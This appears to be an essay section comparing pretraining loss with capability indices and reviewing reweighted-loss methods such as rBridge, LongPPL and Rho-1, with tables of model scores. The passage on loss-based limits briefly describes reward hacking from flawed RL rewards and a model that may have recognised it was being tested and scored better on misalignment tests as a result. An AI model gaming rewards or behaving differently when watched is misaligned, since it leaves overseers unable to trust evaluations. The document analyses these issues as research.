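| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

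The three Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, are Kaplan's main example. Their losses are the same to three decimal places, but their index scores rise by 10.5 points. Someone who saw only the losses would have concluded that Anthropic made no progress in those eight months.

Loss tracks AECI more closely across the full table than this example suggests. The correlation is −0.98 across all ten models and −0.95 among the seven from 2026. Among those seven, a fall of 0.01 in loss went with a rise of about 5.6 points in AECI. At that rate, the Sonnet models' gain would correspond to a fall of about 0.019. These correlations somewhat overstate the link between loss and capability, because pretraining and post-training improved over the same months and any two things that improve steadily will correlate. But a company that makes balanced progress on both could use its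 loss curve as a fair guide to its own models' capabilities.

OpenAI's progress was less balanced, and its models make Kaplan's case better than Anthropic's do.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI took about a year to get from GPT-4o to o3, and the index rose by 22 points while loss stayed virtually constant. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss, so ranking the two models by loss puts them in the wrong order.

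A rise of 22 points in a year is about three times the rate that Ivanov found at fixed loss, if ECI and AECI points are roughly comparable. This is probably because all 19 of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models, so the regression leaves out the jump at the start of the reasoning era, which is the largest known gain from post-training. Using Ivanov's 52% for forecasting means assuming that no similar jump is coming.

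### Post-training is a separate problem from token weights

Kaplan's objection and the complaint about token frequency have different causes, though commentators often conflate them because both lead to the statement that loss misses reasoning. If two copies of one base model are post-trained, the first with light instruction tuning and the second with heavy reinforcement learning on mathematics, the second may solve far more problems. But pretraining loss is a property of the base model they share, so both copies have the same L(c) for every class of tokens c. The sum Σ f(c)·L(c) is therefore the same for both whatever the weights f(c), even if reasoning tokens get all the weight.

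Frequency weighting is a problem only when comparing different base models. Two models might have the same average loss even though one predicts reasoning tokens better and the other predicts common tokens better. A better test corpus or a better weighting would reveal this difference. Researchers have to test the finished model to measure the effects of post-training.

GPT-4o and o1 have equal loss, so they appear to share a base model or to have very similar ones. The same is probably true of the Sonnet models. Kaplan's examples therefore provide almost no evidence about whether pretraining loss gives reasoning the proper weight. GPT-4.5 and o3 have different base models, so weighting could in principle explain part of their reversal, but the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 at constant loss shows that post-training alone was more than enough to produce it.

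The two problems interact because post-training can only build on what the base model has learned. Liu and colleagues showed that networks with equal loss can differ in how well they respond to further training. If rare reasoning skills in a base model make reinforcement learning much more effective, then loss also predicts the finished model's capability less well because it underweights those skills. Ivanov's data can't test this, because each base model had its own post-training. A test would require putting several base models with equal loss through the same reinforcement learning and comparing the results.

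### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants to use perplexity to help set limits on AI development as well as to describe progress. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, AI companies would agree on shared ceilings, defined partly by loss, and no company would train past a ceiling until it had become good enough, by a standard fixed beforehand, at understanding and monitoring how its models behave. A measure that is adequate for charting progress may be unreliable for setting limits, because developers would then have a reason to influence it.

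The first difficulty with limiting pretraining loss is that post-training also makes models more capable. A limit anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Ivanov estimates that capping base-model perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, if the trend in open models also holds for the leading closed ones. The slowdown may be smaller than that, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

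Kaplan's second concern is that developers can easily make loss look worse. A company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or switch to a method such as text diffusion that doesn't minimise cross-entropy. It could also let the format of its training text diverge from that of the test text. These changes needn't weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may still be arbitrarily capable. Making a model look worse on an index like ECI is harder, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

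This weakness is closely tied to frequency weighting. Suppose the test code uses one style of line break and indentation, and a developer trains on another. If the mismatch adds 3 nats per token to the loss on 2% of the test tokens, the average loss rises by 0.06 nats. That is three quarters of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the model has lost no useful ability. An index that gave little weight to such tokens would be harder to inflate in this way, though still vulnerable to the other methods.

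The third drawback is safety. Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more intense reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, four recent models that were post-trained together scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest base model to the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and the largest model was the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which could have improved its score.

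Kaplan still prefers loss to training compute, the measure that regulators use now. Laws in California and New York define frontier models partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan argues that because algorithms have improved so quickly, total training compute is now a much weaker indicator of a model's abilities than pretraining loss. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

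## Losses reweighted toward reasoning and other chosen abilities

If token frequency gives the wrong weights, researchers can choose different ones. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on token i of some text and wᵢ its weight. The reweighted loss is

L_w = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Ordinary pretraining loss sets every wᵢ to 1. Averaging by domain reweights whole collections of text, while most of the methods below choose new text, weight individual tokens, or both.

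Heavier weights can't make up for a shortage of relevant text, so collecting more reasoning text is usually better than raising its weight. Suppose a test corpus has a million tokens, of which 1% are reasoning. For reasoning to get half the total weight, each reasoning token must count 99 times as much as any other token. Half of the index then depends on only 10,000 tokens, and the random error in an average of 10,000 losses is about ten times that in an average of a million.

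### Weights learned from benchmark scores

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, learn a separate set of token weights for each benchmark. They start with 550 examples drawn from the benchmarks themselves, 50 of them with written-out reasoning. A small language model reads this text, and a trainable layer on top of it gives each token a weight. For any model they want to assess, they calculate

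C = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ ln p(tᵢ | context),

where N is the number of characters in the text. They then predict the model's accuracy as

A = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(C − β))),

where γ is the accuracy of random guessing and α and β are fitted constants. The fitting alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, they choose the α and β that best match the known scores of a group of models. With α and β fixed, they adjust the weights to reduce the remaining squared error. They repeat this until the predictions stop improving.

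Ge and colleagues used data from more than 50 open models, fitting the weights mostly on smaller models and testing them on larger ones. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from their mean squared errors. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Learned weights | Equal weights | Loss on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
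| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The first two columns use the same text, so the difference between them comes from the token weights. Learned weights did much better than equal weights on exams, reasoning and mathematics, but slightly worse on HellaSwag, which tests everyday knowledge. This is roughly what we would expect if ordinary loss already gives suitable weights to everyday language. In the BBH examples that Ge and colleagues show, the heaviest weights fall on tokens that a model can predict only by drawing conclusions from the context.

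However, the method has many free parameters, because it fits a weight for every token using the scores of about 40 models. On MMLU, its typical error was 0.5 points for those models and 3.8 points for held-out ones. Many of the models were also chat versions that had gone through post-training, so the weighted loss may partly reflect how post-training changed their predictions.

In a second test, closer to the problem of comparing training recipes, Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same sources. They fitted the weights using the open models and early versions from both series, then predicted the scores of later versions. For the test series, the typical error was 2.5 points on BBH and 6.4 on GSM8K. Learned weights can apparently still predict scores after some change in the training data, at least when the fit includes early versions of the models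 being predicted.

### Reasoning traces from a stronger model

Small models are cheap to train, but they score near chance on hard reasoning benchmarks, so their scores are of little use for choosing a training corpus. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, get around this with a method called rBridge. A strong model writes out its reasoning on each benchmark problem, and the small model only has to predict that text. The loss on each token is then

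−ln p_small(token) × w(token),

where w is the strong model's own probability for the token. Since the two models may split text differently, the researchers spread the strong model's probabilities over letters and average them within each of the small model's tokens. They also rescale the weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the strong model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, their weights would be 0, 0.8 and 1, and the first token would drop out entirely.

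rBridge gives little weight to tokens that a strong model is unsure about, in order to play down formatting and arbitrary wording. But this also plays down real decisions, such as which method to try next, because a strong model may be unsure there too.

Koh and colleagues saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model at points between 250 billion and 3.75 trillion training tokens. They used each version to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens from the same corpus. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and common sense.

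| Measure taken on the small model | R² of the fit | Average error on held-out versions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.304 | 3.71 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.485 | 5.17 |
| Loss on reasoning traces, equal weights | 0.867 | 1.46 |
| Loss on reasoning traces, rBridge weights | 0.874 | 1.38 |

Changing the text accounts for about 98% of the reduction in error from the second row to the last, and weighting the tokens accounts for the rest. Changing the text helps partly because benchmark answers often look unlike anything in a pretraining corpus, while the traces read more like ordinary continuous prose. The small model's loss was about 75% lower on the traces, on average.

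rBridge also ranked 25 training corpora by how well a 1.2-billion-parameter model would do after training on them. Using models with 3.7 to 98 million parameters, it ordered about 81% of pairs correctly, and it needed at least 100 times less compute than the best alternative for the same accuracy. This result covers only two fairly easy question sets, because scores on harder benchmarks were too noisy at the target size.

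rBridge does much worse when the models have little in common. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.33 for rBridge and 0.36 for plain loss on FineWeb web text. These were finished models with different post-training, so the low figure for plain loss isn't a fair test of pretraining loss. The rBridge result does show that a loss on reasoning text can fail to rank models built with different recipes, even when it works very well within one recipe.

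### The likelihood of a reference solution

Some benchmarks come with a worked solution to each problem. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, asked whether the probability a model gives to that solution predicts its pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They averaged the probability over all problems to get a single number, G, and fitted

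−ln(pass-at-k) = ξ + K·(−ln G)^κ,

with separate constants ξ, K and κ for each k. For comparison, they also fitted a law based only on training compute and another based on model size and training tokens.

The researchers used 128 GSM8K problems and saved versions of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All three laws predicted the largest model's performance about equally well, though the solution-based law was slightly more accurate for small k and slightly less accurate for large k. Its constants were more stable, barely changing even when the researchers fitted them only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The other two laws' constants settled only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

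G also gives problems implicit weights, which nobody chose for their own sake. The probability of a whole solution is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks fast with length. At a loss of 0.5 nats per token, a 100-token solution has a probability of e^(−50) and a 200-token solution has a probability of e^(−100), so their average depends almost entirely on the shorter one. G therefore mostly reflects the problems with the shortest and most predictable solutions.

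Schaeffer and colleagues found it surprising that the method worked, because a problem usually has a huge number of correct solutions and a model may never write the one in the answer key. The result comes from one benchmark and one model family trained on one corpus, where plain loss would probably have predicted performance well too.

### Tokens that depend on distant context

Long documents are a clear example of how an average loss can hide poor predictions of important tokens. A model can predict most words of a novel from the preceding page, so it can have a low loss even if it ignores everything earlier. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that LLaMA 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, had a similar perplexity to models built for long texts, even though it can't handle such texts.

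Fang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, propose a measure called LongPPL that counts only the tokens for which distant context matters. To find them, a model predicts each token twice, once from the full context and once from only the last K tokens. The gain from distant context is

dᵢ = ln p(tᵢ | full context) − ln p(tᵢ | last K tokens).

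LongPPL is the perplexity on tokens whose dᵢ is above one threshold and whose log-probability given the full context is above another. All other tokens have a weight of zero. LongPPL's correlation with scores on long-context benchmarks was as strong as −0.96.

Unlike the Capability Salience Vector, LongPPL needs no benchmark scores to set its weights, because it defines the ability through the text. But that definition is narrow. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tests how well several measures rank different styles of written reasoning for Gemma 3 4B. Plain perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62. The reasoning was short, so it contained little distant context, and dropping most tokens discarded useful information.

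Fang and colleagues blame the failure of perplexity on averaging over unrepresentative tokens, not on the use of log-probabilities. Veličković and colleagues found a flaw in perplexity even on a single token, so they think the use of log-probabilities is also a problem.

### Training on selected tokens

Researchers can also change the weights during training. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, did this by training only on tokens that looked useful. They first trained a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text. For each token in the main corpus, they calculated the excess loss,

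excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model.

A high excess loss suggests that the token is learnable and resembles the high-quality text. A random phone number has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is low. In each batch, the researchers trained the model only on the loss from the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss. The model still read the other tokens as context.

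The Rho-1 researchers continued training two existing models on OpenWebMath, a dataset of about 14 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. Each method processed 15 billion tokens, but Rho-1 applied the loss to only 9 billion of them for the smaller model and 10.5 billion for the larger one.

| Starting model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | All tokens | 6.4% | 2.4% | 21.6% |
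| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Selected tokens | 29.8% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | All tokens | 42.9% | 22.2% | 55.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Selected tokens | 66.9% | 31.0% | 66.2% |

Rho-1 reached the accuracy of ordinary training on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens. The larger model came close to DeepSeekMath, a model of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens. The headline figure of 3% as many tokens excludes the text that Mistral's developers had already used to train the base model. Leaving 30–40% of the tokens out of the loss doesn't reduce compute by the same share, because the model must still process them.

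Much of the gain probably came from the reference model. Lin and colleagues trained it on half a billion tokens of mathematics, some of it written by GPT models, so it added information about which tokens resemble worked problems. When they trained the reference on the corpus itself, OpenWebMath, the best version of token selection raised TinyLlama's average on six tests by only 3.3 points, far less than when the reference was trained on a sample of the desired text.

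The experiment still counts against plain loss as a capability index. During training, higher accuracy went with lower loss on the selected tokens and higher loss on the unselected ones. If loss fell by 0.12 nats on the selected 60% of tokens and rose by 0.16 on the other 40%, roughly the ranges in the published charts, the plain average would fall by only 0.6 × 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.008 nats. A developer who judged the method by that average would see almost no benefit, even though it more than quadrupled TinyLlama's GSM8K score.

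Later researchers have applied the idea to other abilities. Fang and colleagues turned LongPPL into a fine-tuning loss that gives more weight to tokens that need distant context, and report consistent gains on long-context benchmarks. Lin and colleagues ran a broader test, using token selection while training on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics. Selection raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points. The gains were mostly much larger in code and mathematics than in common sense, so even a general-purpose selection favoured some abilities over others.

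### Whether chosen weights carry over

The weights that work best depend heavily on the task. Patel and colleagues built 80 measures from a model's predictions on expert solutions by combining ten statistics, such as the loss or whether the right token was among the top five guesses, with eight ways of weighting tokens. The best single measure, even when chosen with full knowledge of the scores, had an average rank correlation of only 0.62. A combination of many measures, fitted on four benchmarks and tested on two others, reached 0.81. So weights can carry over to new reasoning tests, although the final ranking included the models used for fitting.

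Their results give little support to the idea that rare tokens deserve more weight. For ranking models, the measure that the procedure chose most often was the share of correct top guesses with "inverse frequency" weights. Each weight is 1 minus the token type's frequency. If frequency means share of tokens, the weights are nearly equal, since a type that makes up 5% of the text gets 0.95 and a very rare one gets almost 1. For ranking training corpora, the best measure gave more weight to frequent tokens. Both measures use expert solutions, so the choice of text again seems to matter more than the treatment of rare tokens.

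rBridge and the measures of Patel and colleagues also rely on text written by particular models, so they may favour models trained on similar text, as Magic's reasoning test may have done. If a reweighted loss became a public yardstick, developers could improve their results by adding solutions in the same style to their training data. Using several experts, as Patel and colleagues did, or solutions written by people would reduce this risk.

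The larger drawback is that reweighting gives up plain loss's neutrality between tasks. Weights fitted to benchmarks miss whatever the benchmarks leave out. They would also make it harder to measure algorithmic progress over many years, because a researcher would have to decide whether to judge a 2015 model by the tasks people care about in 2026. A reweighted loss is better suited to narrower jobs where the developer has already decided what matters, such as choosing between two corpora for a model that should be good at mathematics.

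### Predicting benchmark scores from compute

If the aim is to forecast a particular benchmark, researchers can leave out loss altogether. The power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores predicts accuracy Q from training compute C alone:

−ln Q = A / C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They compared the direct method with the usual two-stage method, which predicts a loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss. The average error on larger models was about 1.5 points for the direct method and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two versions of the two-stage method. Loss tracked accuracy closely in their data, but small errors in the first stage grew in the second.

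Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 small models and used them to predict the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tests. The table averages the relative errors they report.

| Method | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Through loss on the correct answers | 5.9% | 6.1% |
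| Through loss on C4 web text | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Directly from model size and data | 6.8% | 7.1% |

Their direct formula had seven constants to fit, compared with two in the formula above. They also made predictions for models with roughly 80 to 200 times the compute of the largest of their small models, while Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7. Either difference could explain why the direct method did worse.

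The middle row is more surprising because it shows that tailoring the loss to the task doesn't always help. Plain web loss had a lower average error than the loss on correct answers for both models. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer the loss on correct answers because it was better on MMLU, the test they cared about most. All their models shared a training mix, so this result agrees with the evidence that plain loss works well within one recipe.

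Direct prediction also depends on the training recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, the law still fitted eight general tests, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A developer would need a new set of runs for every change of corpus, but those runs could provide a compute multiplier for each benchmark. If an old and a new recipe have the same α but different constants A_old and A_new, the old one needs (A_old/A_new)^(1/α) times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Reporting these multipliers separately would let readers choose their own weights, though small models that score at chance on a benchmark would give no multiplier for it.
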